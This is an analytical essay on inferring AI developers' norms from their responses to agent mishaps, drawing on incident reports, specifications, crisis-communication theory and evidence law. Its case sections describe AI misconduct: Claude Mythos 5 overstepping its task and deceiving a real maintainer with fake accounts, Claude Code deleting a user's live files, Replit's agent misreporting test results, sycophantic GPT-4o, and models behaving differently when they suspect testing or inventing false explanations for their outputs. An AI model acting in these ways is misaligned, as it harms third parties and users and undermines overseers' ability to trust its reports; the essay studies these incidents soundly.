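OpenAI and Anthropic publish specifications, so readers can use those companies' mishaps to check inferences like those drawn about Google, Replit and xAI. A reader can infer from the company's response alone what it seems to have wanted, then compare that with what it had already written. The reader may infer a rule that is in the text, miss one that is there, or infer one that is not.

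Both companies cite their own specifications when they explain what went wrong. Google has no such text to cite, so anyone who wants to know how well the method works at a company like Google has to ignore those citations.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. This mishap involved a chatbot rather than an agent, but few companies have explained a mishap so fully.

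By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

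For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. The frank answer wins if only the primary signal counts, but if the two signals are averaged, the flattering answer wins by half a point, even though nobody at the company decided that flattery was good.

OpenAI also admitted to misjudging its checks before the release:

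- **Tests on fixed sets of questions** generally looked good, but none of those it ran before a release tracked sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** were the only ones to raise a doubt. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

The company released the update because users seemed to like it, which it later called "the wrong call".

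OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, linked to the "avoid_sycophancy" section of the Model Spec, and the copy on Longterm Wiki shows that the link led to the 11 April version, from two weeks before the update. There, OpenAI told the model that it exists to help users rather than flatter them, and that it should not change its position just to agree with someone. If a user asked for criticism, the model was supposed to give constructive feedback.

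A reader who knew only about the withdrawal and the explanations would have correctly inferred a rule against flattery. The same reader might also have inferred a rule against feeding a user's anger or encouraging rash decisions, which the section on sycophancy did not spell out. OpenAI came closer to such a rule in October 2025 by adding guidance to the Model Spec on not reinforcing ungrounded beliefs and not encouraging emotional reliance on the model. The response may therefore have shown part of a norm before OpenAI wrote it into the specification, although the company could have had other reasons for adding the guidance six months later.

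The changes OpenAI made in May were mostly to its procedures. It said that behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the user trials looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. It also conceded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own".

That concession shows that a specification can be an unreliable guide to what a company wants. Until 27 April the Model Spec contained a rule against flattery, but in practice OpenAI had given more weight to users' approval, so its actions that month reflected its priorities more accurately than the rule did.

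### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as was its practice then. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

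In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose developers were not involved in the exercise. It posed as a human contributor and used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute had relied on an unstated norm of its own. It had not told the agent to avoid manipulating people, because with models that had been through alignment training "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". But writing the norm down might not have been enough. In some runs the prompt mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that route anyway in seven of ten such runs.

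Anthropic's public account developed over eleven weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Does it judge the model's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely | No |
| 31 August | Announced an in-depth analysis of this and other incidents | Partly, since it reportedly accepted that the model's behavior had contributed |
| 23 October | Published its assessment | Yes |

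The August statement comes from Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic announced the analysis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behavior, paused some external cyber tests, and tightened its containment and monitoring.

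In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) finally addressed the conduct itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company judged the model's going beyond the task separately from its dishonesty. It rated the first somewhat less severe than in an earlier test, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. This time the model had tried permitted methods first, and the faulty instructions had made success "very difficult, if not impossible". But Anthropic rated the dishonesty worse than in the earlier test, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty", because it had never before seen a model manipulate real people in this way.

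Anthropic's constitution supports both judgments. Anthropic does not make honesty an absolute rule, but it comes close, writing that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. The standards of good professional work it lists include staying within what one has been asked and authorized to do, and not deceiving third parties on behalf of whoever gave the instructions. In a risk report, Anthropic also counts actions "contrary to Claude's constitution" among the dangers it assesses.

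An exception in Anthropic's constitution could have complicated the verdict. The ban on lying applies to sincere statements, which do not include role-play that a user has set up. If Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its lies might seem to be part of such role-play.

That defense is weak, according to the institute's follow-up study. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model into simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anthropic also tells Claude in the constitution to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal.

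Anthropic replayed the run from early points, without real internet access, and Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed, the rate fell to 13%. Anthropic's decision to test this is evidence that it thought awareness of harm to real people should have stopped the model. Awareness helped much less once the attack was under way. The model stopped by itself in 2% of replays from those later points, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real.

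Anthropic reports that newer models began the attack in no more than 13% of replays. But the institute found that newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested, so it couldn't tell whether they had improved or were only behaving well for the test.

### Claude Code follows 614 links, September 2026

In September 2026 a developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from his working project in 103 seconds. He had been using it to repair software that analyzes historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and the first ten of eleven repairs went well.

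For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what followed:

1. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy.
2. The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk, here to the working project.
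3. The script went through the junctions and deleted what it found on the other side. If the mirror's `data` folder is a junction to the project's real `data` folder, emptying the first empties the second.
4. The script's log counted 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counted the rest as live files.

The script also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. All of this comes from his own analysis, which nobody has independently confirmed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that he has since deleted his Reddit post about it.

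Once the script had finished, the agent addressed him by name and told him to stop and read its message. It wrote "I broke something", which Fadilpašić (2026) uses as a headline. The warning came too late to save the files, but it may have kept him from continuing to work and making recovery harder.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly. Other users did, and according to a bot that summarizes Reddit discussions, they concluded that the developer had neglected basic practices, such as keeping a remote backup. One technical restriction, Claude Code's built-in sandbox, was also unavailable to him because, as Antipov points out, it does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux.

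The agent's message fits Anthropic's constitution well, since the professional standards there include honesty about what one did and about any mistakes. Replit's agent had misreported test results and wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. But the message is poor evidence of what Anthropic wanted, because Gemini CLI also confessed at once, and Google has published no such rule. Claude agents also don't always sound so alarmed. Another one replied "Sorry, typo" after wiping a developer's home directory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

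The deletion is harder to match to a rule. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions, and says that the moment before one is usually the best time to pause for a person's confirmation. But the user had in effect asked the agent to delete the old mirror, and the agent thought it was deleting only that. If it had asked to delete the old mirror, he would probably have agreed. As in Gupta's case, a check would have helped, here for links that led out of the folder. "Special care" can be read to include such a check, but the constitution is too general to give a specific instruction about links.

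### Scoring the inferences

The table treats Anthropic's August statement and October assessment as separate responses, because a reader would have drawn different conclusions from them.

| Response | Written rules it would have revealed | A written rule it would have missed | A false rule it might have suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update and explains why | Do not flatter users | Give the same facts however the user phrases the question | Keep users satisfied over the long term |
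| Anthropic's first statement on Mythos 5, August | None | Do not deceive people | Staying in bounds is the tester's job, not the model's |
| Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, October | Do not deceive people, and stay within the task | If a task cannot be done as set, say so | Breaking limits is more acceptable when the task is impossible |
| Anthropic's apparent silence on the 48,218 files | None | Take special care before destructive actions | Lost files are the user's problem |

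Readers could easily infer a false rule from OpenAI's promise to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction" when it collects feedback, because they could mistake this training method for the goal. A user might be happy for years with a model that praises everything he writes, but the Model Spec would still count that praise as flattery.

The October assessment could mislead a reader more seriously. Anthropic treated the nearly impossible task as a reason to rate the overreach as less severe. Someone who read only a short incident report, without the constitution, might mistake that mitigating circumstance for permission to break some rules when the task can't be done within them. In the constitution, Anthropic takes the opposite position, that it is fine for Claude to report that it can't see a way to do the task, and much better than getting around a safeguard.

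Both uninformative responses came from Anthropic, which had rules on the subject. If it had never published its constitution, its call for a conversation about testing would have looked much like Amazon's explanation of its outages, which also didn't address the agent's conduct. A reader might have concluded that Anthropic had no view on whether its model should lie to strangers. So silence from Google or xAI doesn't indicate that either company lacks a rule.

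OpenAI's long explanation was more useful than the size of its fix. Withdrawing a whole model showed only that OpenAI disliked something about it, and readers learned what that was from the explanation. Among the companies without a specification, xAI came closest to explaining itself this fully, in its apology of July 2025. If xAI's account was true, the inferences about Grok's priorities are therefore probably safer than those about most of the deleted-file incidents.

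### How little three cases can prove

These cases are here because they are well documented or widely reported. They are not a representative sample, and a different selection could have produced different scores. Bot Mutiny links to two more Claude mishaps from the same autumn. In one, the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. In the other, it bypassed a paywall to get vote counts.

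Three cases are also far too few to show that the method is reliable. Even if the cases had been chosen at random and a reader had inferred the right rule in all three, a method that works only 37% of the time would do that about once in twenty attempts (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

A match between a response and a specification is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's constitution covers most of what anyone would call good conduct, and almost any sensible guess will match something in it. "Do not deceive strangers" would have been a safe guess about nearly any company before Mythos 5 did anything. The responses were less reliable guides to how a company ranks its rules and what exceptions it allows, which are harder to guess.

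Companies that publish specifications may also explain themselves better than others. Their staff have agreed on words for what a model should and shouldn't do, and they know that outsiders will compare their explanations with the published text. The method could therefore work moderately well on OpenAI but fail on a company whose engineers have never settled how a model should behave.

A fairer trial would use many more incidents and divide the work among three groups. The first group, who had not read any specification, would write down the rules they inferred from each response, including which rule should take priority in a conflict. The second would mix in plausible rules that nobody had inferred. The third would check the whole list against the specifications without knowing which rules had been inferred. If the inferred rules matched no more often than the invented ones, we would have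 learned nothing from the responses beyond common sense.

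## Why a fix may not show what the developer intended

Until somebody runs such a trial, readers have to judge each fix by asking how likely the developer would have been to make it without an existing rule. Almost any company will do something after its agent wipes a customer's database, so a response of that kind is weak evidence that the company already had a rule.

### Two hypotheses and some invented numbers

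Suppose an agent deletes a user's files, and the developer then adds an instruction to ask before deleting. One hypothesis is that the developer already held this norm, meaning its engineers would have agreed on it if asked the day before, and the other is that it held no such norm. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

A reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer held the norm before the mishap. She also thinks that 80% of developers who held it would make this fix, as would 70% of those who did not. Out of 200 developers, 100 of each kind, 150 would make the fix, and 80 of them would have held the norm. Seeing the fix should therefore raise her estimate only from 50% to about 53%.

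Now suppose she finds a rule against unrequested deletion in a prompt dated a month before the mishap. She thinks 60% of developers with the norm would have written it where outsiders can find it, and only 5% of the others would have such a line, perhaps copied from another company's prompt. Of the 65 developers with the line, 60 (92%) hold the norm.

| What the reader finds | Probability if the developer held the norm | Probability if it did not | Her belief afterwards |
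|---|---|---|---|
| A fix | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% |
| No fix | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
| A rule dated before the mishap | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% |
| No such rule | 0.4 | 0.95 | 30% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely it is if the developer has the norm than if it doesn't. A developer with the norm is more likely to make the fix than to have a findable rule, but the rule is far better evidence because developers without the norm rarely have one. For Google, Replit and xAI, she usually finds no rule, as in the last row. That lowers her belief that the developer has the norm but doesn't come close to excluding it.

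The figure of 0.05 is also appropriate only for a specific rule. A vague phrase such as Google's "efficient and safe assistance" would barely change her initial view.

Each additional fix of the same kind adds only a little evidence, multiplying the odds by 8/7. Five would raise her estimate to 66%, and she would need about nineteen to match the single dated rule. These figures assume the fixes are independent, but a company that makes five changes in the week after a scandal may have made them all for one reason.

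### Repairing the company's image

The figure of 0.7 stands for every reason a developer might have to make the fix without having held the norm. Reputation is the most obvious. Benoit (1997), in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, sorts what a company under attack can say into five strategies, and AI companies have used all five:

| Strategy | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
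| Denial | Denies the act or shifts the blame | Amazon attributes an outage to user error |
| Evasion of responsibility | Pleads an accident, good intentions, or a lack of information or control | xAI says someone got around its review process |
| Reducing offensiveness | Plays down the harm, praises its own record or compensates the victim | Replit offers a refund |
| Corrective action | Repairs the damage or promises to prevent a repeat | Railway delays deletions |
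| Mortification | Confesses and asks for forgiveness | xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic posts |

On this view, a fix can also affect what people think of the company. Benoit argues that a company's image depends on what its audience believes happened, and that even an innocent company can gain by announcing plans to prevent a repeat. In his example, somebody poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and customers died. The maker successfully denied responsibility but still introduced tamper-resistant packaging, and it gave up capsules after a second poisoning.

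The new packaging does not show that the maker had been following a rule about seals before the first death. The maker surely never wanted anybody to poison its customers, but that was clear without the packaging. Fixes to AI agents, similarly, often confirm a norm that was never in doubt, such as Replit's wish not to lose its customers' data, without settling the one in question, such as whether its agent should have obeyed a freeze.

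W. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, a rival account, gives even less reason to treat a fix as evidence of what the developer intended. His slides from the Institute for PR (2013) include corrective action, along with sympathy, in a basic response that a company gives before it assesses the threat to its reputation and decides how much blame to accept. A summary of his guidelines, *Situational crisis communication theory*, recommends "rebuild" strategies, which include apologies, when the public strongly blames the company, and denial when the crisis is only a rumor. A company that took this advice would fix the problem in every real crisis and apologize according to how much people blamed it, regardless of what its engineers had believed beforehand.

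Studies favor different response strategies. In an experiment on a harmful product, *Prescribing versus describing* found that reducing the offensiveness of the event did more for a company's reputation than the other four strategies, including corrective action. *No Excuses* found that people saw confession and corrective action as the stronger apologies. These results are compatible, because a statement can sound like a real apology without doing the most for the company's reputation. But two developers with the same norm could respond differently because their advisers had read different studies.

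Chon, Kim and Tam (2022) point out that both theories explain how organizations use messages to reach their own goals. We can't use them to determine whether a particular company was sincere, and a company can be sincere and strategic at once. They also explain announcements better than quiet edits. Few customers will read the pull request in which Google's engineers rewrote Gemini CLI's prompt, so concern for image doesn't explain that change well.

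### What courts do with later repairs

Lawyers also affect what a company says and does. Benoit notes that they may advise against some strategies, and that a confession can invite lawsuits. American courts have long had to decide whether a repair counts as a confession.

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may not admit a later safety measure as proof of negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. If a customer sues over a deleted database and the developer has since added a confirmation box, the customer's lawyer can't use the box to prove that the product was defective without it.

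The committee that proposed the rule gave two reasons for it. The first was that a repair is not really an admission, since it is "equally consistent with injury by mere accident" or with carelessness by the victim. The committee quoted an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before. But it conceded that this reason alone was not enough to exclude the evidence, because the repair might still reflect fault. It put more weight on the second reason, which was to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

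Readers outside a courtroom don't have to follow a policy designed for trials, so they can give weak evidence a little weight. Bramwell's point still applies to them, and it is close to the comparison of 0.8 with 0.7. The policy reason also has some force, because if journalists treat every published prompt edit as a confession, developers will have a reason to stop publishing their prompts.

A court may still admit evidence of a repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. It can also help prove who controlled something or whether a precaution was feasible, if the parties dispute those points. In one case the committee cites, a road contractor put out warning signs after an accident, which helped show that he controlled that stretch of road. In another, an aircraft maker's later design changes helped show that a safer design was possible.

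A fix made after an agent's mishap is good evidence that the company controlled what it changed and that the change was feasible. Replit showed both when it separated its databases. Railway's delay on deletions showed that it could make them reversible whichever agent requested them. Neither fix shows what anyone wanted the agent to do.

A 1997 amendment made clear that the rule excludes only measures taken after the injury. The rule would not cover a prompt from the month before a deletion, although a judge could exclude the prompt on other grounds.

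Courts disagree about which steps count as measures, and the rule's text does not protect an explanation as such. *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* adds that a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser is admissible to prove the defect. A company may therefore find it safer to repair its product than to explain the repair. If it changes its agent and says almost nothing, it may have a clear view of what the agent did wrong but be following a lawyer's advice not to say so.

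### Cheap repairs and new norms

Editing a system prompt is much quicker than retraining a model, so a company may change the prompt first, whatever it thinks caused the problem. xAI did this when Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions. A company may also choose the wording of a new line more because it worked in brief testing than because it describes good conduct.

An expensive fix is better evidence that the developer holds the norm than a cheap one. Suppose that 40% of developers with the norm would make a costly fix, but only 10% of those without it would. Both figures are lower than for the cheap fix, but a reader who thought it 50% likely that the developer held the norm should raise that to 80% after seeing the costly one. A change that brings bad publicity is also better evidence, as when xAI restored Grok's "politically incorrect" line. One very large customer could still persuade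 a company with no view of its own to pay for a fix, so it helps to know who complained.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the developer formed the rule in response to the mishap, as probably happened at xAI when Grok began consulting Musk's posts. Outsiders see the same alarm and the same fix whether a company has just formed a rule or has held it for years. Amjad Masad said the deletion "should never be possible", but outsiders can't tell from this when Replit came to think so.

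Whether a rule predates the fix matters more for some purposes than for others. A customer choosing a coding agent today can rely on a rule the developer adopted last month as much as on an old one, provided it lasts. But somebody who wants to know whether the company broke its own standards, or what its engineers were trying to build in 2025, needs evidence of the rule that applied before the fix.

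### Why watching for longer does not settle it

Even a reader who could observe everything a developer ever did could not work out its aims from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how a machine might infer what a person wants from how the person behaves.

The model of the person has two components. A reward function, R, scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. A planner, p, contains all the person's skill, bias and error, and turns R into a policy, π, which gives the person's action in every situation. The observer knows π completely and looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

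The difficulty is that every possible reward function fits. Whatever R is, one can choose a planner that ignores it and produces π regardless. Here are three absurd pairs that fit any behavior at all, applied to an invented developer that releases an agent, sees it delete files and adds an instruction to ask first:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the developer |
|---|---|---|
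| Produces π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Always picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for what it in fact does, 0 for anything else | It wanted all of its own acts, including the release of an agent that deletes files |
| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for what it in fact does, 0 for anything else | It wanted to do none of what it did, and fails every time |

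When too many theories fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of the planner and the rewards. The absurd pairs are among the simplest, because a program that already describes the behavior needs only a few more lines to produce them. A sensible pair takes a longer program, because it has to specify each of the person's biases and how strong it is. Reversing both the planner and the rewards in a sensible pair produces another pair that fits equally well and takes a program of about the same length, but has the opposite aims.

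The claims about simplicity are less certain than the basic result. They assume a "reasonable" programming language, but nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely, and the claim that sensible accounts need longer programs is a conjecture.

To get further, an observer has to add normative assumptions, the paper's term for beliefs about what people tend to want and how well they pursue it. These can't come from the observations alone. The paper calls its result "no reason for despair" because people judge one another's aims all the time and often agree, which means they must already share many such assumptions.

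Readers of corporate statements also share the assumptions that software companies want to keep their customers and that most engineers are fairly competent. These are enough to rule out all three developers in the table. The theorem is therefore too pessimistic about companies, which also leave dated documents and employ people who can testify. But a company is harder to interpret than a person in one respect, because it may have no single set of aims, as the former xAI engineer's lawsuit suggests.

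Different combinations of aims and competence can explain the same conduct by a developer. Gemini CLI's prompt may lack a folder check because careful engineers did not want one, or because careless engineers wanted one but left it out. Similarly, xAI could have stopped updating its public prompts because it changed its mind or because it neglected the task. Another six months without an update would fit both explanations equally well.

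Evidence about competence would help more. If xAI had kept every other public page current and let only the prompts go out of date, neglect would be a less likely explanation. The probabilities in the first example also depend on competence, since a reader who gives a fix a probability of 0.8 if the developer held the norm is assuming that such a developer usually manages to act on what it believes.

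### The agent's own explanation

Reports of a mishap often quote the agent. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Gemini CLI described its own "gross incompetence". Such statements are poor evidence of what caused the agent's actions and even poorer evidence of the developer's policy.

When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model generates new text from the conversation so far. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes this as a separate computation, which may not involve whatever caused the original decision. The user's demands also shape the text. Goedecke makes this point in *Do not yell at the language model* about the apology that Replit's agent wrote on request.

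Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how models explain their answers when the researchers have planted the cause. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which normally included Albert Einstein more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, that told it to leave Einstein out for either a hateful reason (the model hates humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists have misused his name). Most of the lists then omitted him, and the researchers asked the models why.

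| Model | Admitted the hateful reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

When the models didn't admit the real reason, they typically invented a respectable one, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. The researchers defined admitting the reason strictly, so the true rates of admission may be somewhat higher. Planted reasoning is also an artificial case. Still, a model that gives a false reason for leaving out Einstein may also give one for a deletion, for instance by blaming panic when the harness had failed to show it an error message.

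A perceptive-sounding confession is not necessarily a sign of good judgment. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three exam answers to their writers' ages and sexes, then told them the correct matches and asked for explanations. One model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six when it saw the answers without any context. Because the study used only three answers, it shows that this can happen but not how often. Similarly, *From Apology to Action* (2026) found that in strategic games between agents, an apology was limited evidence of whether the agent would cooperate afterward.

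Ordinary progress reports have a related weakness. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions with real developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Any summary leaves things out, but the reports also drifted towards the agent's original plan as its actions departed from that plan, and a destructive mistake is often such a departure. The paper draws no conclusion about how many reports were false, because its automated check for false reports disagreed too often with a human reader.

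People also explain their own behavior badly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which healthy people gave plausible but wrong reasons for their choices. But a person at least has a continuous memory of the event and can face consequences for lying about it.

Training may improve models' explanations. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a trained model can describe its own behavior better than the examples it learned from. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) taught models to predict how editing a prompt would change their answers. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. None of the agents in the 2025 mishaps is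 known to have had such training.

The same researchers have a better way to find a cause. They change one thing and run the model again. Google's open model Gemma kept misstating the range of a function whose parameters were named `max` and `min`. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. In a more worrying case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The researchers traced this to a line in the system prompt about being "direct, honest, and bold". A complete investigation costs one or two dollars.

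Developers can do this with a mishap if they have kept the full transcript, as xAI says it did with Grok's old instructions and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. The result is far more informative than an apology, but it identifies what triggered the act, not what the company wanted.

An agent's only sources on its developer's policy are its training and the text in front of it. If it quotes an instruction that outsiders can verify, as the agent in the PocketOS case apparently did, its expressions of remorse add no evidence beyond the instruction itself.

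### Which mishaps and fixes outsiders see

The cases that reach the public are also an unusual selection. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that an incident must meet to appear in a public database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must attribute it to AI, a record must survive, somebody must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definitions. If two-thirds of the remaining incidents met each condition in turn (an invented figure), about 9% would meet all six.

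Incidents are more likely to get through these stages if they involve sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers. In one example that Mengesha and colleagues give of an incident likely to get through, an American chatbot's shocking output goes viral and the company then issues a statement. This is nearly what happened with Grok. An agent that makes small unrequested edits to thousands of projects is much less likely to appear, although we might learn more from such edits about what its developer tolerates.

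Some victims also have reasons to keep quiet. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that people who use AI at work without permission may conceal it, and an employee whose unapproved agent has lost a shared folder is unlikely to call a reporter. The databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Fewer reports of deleted files therefore won't by themselves show that developers have solved the problem.

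Better records exist, but the public can't read them. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and California requires reports of some very severe ones. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither requires anyone to publish the reports.

Few incidents draw an informative response. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found 48 with at least one report that the editors had tagged as a response. By the database's own definition, 97% of the tagged reports were not official responses. In the few that were, companies said they intended to learn from the incident but did not say what they would do differently. In statements obtained by journalists or regulators, companies often blamed the user or another company. The data end in March 2025, before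 most of the cases here, but they suggest Replit, xAI and Railway were unusual in explaining as much as they did.

Some fixes are made in training, where nobody outside the company can see them. Suppose that 80% of developers with the norm still fix the problem, but half of them do it by retraining and announce nothing, so outsiders see a fix in only 40% of cases. Suppose also that developers without the norm care more about being seen to act, and 60% of them make a visible fix. A reader who was 50% confident that a developer had the norm should now drop to 40% after seeing a fix. Real developers may not behave like this, but hidden fixes could make a visible fix evidence against the norm.

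Outsiders can sometimes detect a change in training by giving an old model and a new one the same task in the same harness. But if only the new model stops to ask, that may be just because it is more capable in general.

### Evidence that narrows the field

A defender of the method can accept all this and reply that the rival explanations predict different behavior. If a company acts to protect its image, its fixes should follow press coverage and may lapse when the coverage stops. If it fears a lawsuit, it should do more to fix the problem than to explain it. If it already held the norm, there should be evidence of that from before the mishap, and the company should apply the same rule in products that nobody has complained about.

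Fixes that follow near misses would be especially useful evidence of what a developer intended, since a company gets no publicity from fixing a problem that never became public. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses. Coding agents have no known equivalent, although people sometimes report near misses on open bug trackers like Gemini CLI's.

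The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgment, and a particularly good example of one kind can outrank a poor example of the kind above it.

| Evidence | Example | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A specific rule dated before the mishap | OpenAI's rule against flattery | The company wrote the rule but gave other aims priority |
| A test of the same conduct from before the mishap | Anthropic's tests for destructive actions | The company was only measuring the behavior |
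| A choice the company repeats or keeps at some cost | xAI's restored line on "politically incorrect" claims | One powerful person or customer insisted |
| An instruction fix that engineers explain and keep | Google's rule that a question is not permission to edit | Complaints created the norm |
| A detailed official account of the cause | xAI's apology of July 2025 | The company chose which cause to admit |
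| A technical restriction | Railway's delay on deletions | It protects the data whatever the agent should have done |
| A bare apology, a refund or blame for the user | Replit's refund | Image or legal advice |
| Silence | Google's, after Gemini broke into three companies | Almost anything |
| The agent's own explanation | The Replit agent's letter | The user asked for it |

Tests rank high because someone had to decide in advance which result would count as a failure. They rank below a written rule because a test may cover only a narrow version of the conduct, and outsiders seldom see exactly what it checked. An official account of the cause ranks below a lasting instruction because the company can write it once, for the public, and never act on it. The agent's explanation ranks last, below even the company's silence, because it is not something the company did.

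Repeated responses count for more when they come from separate decisions. Google released its rule about questions and its plan mode together, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. If a different Google team had adopted the same rule a year later, without a scandal to prompt it, that would count almost as a second. The order in which a reader finds the evidence doesn't change the final probability, but it can make a fix seem more revealing than it is. In the first example, learning of the fix after the dated rule raises the reader's confidence only from 92% to 93%.
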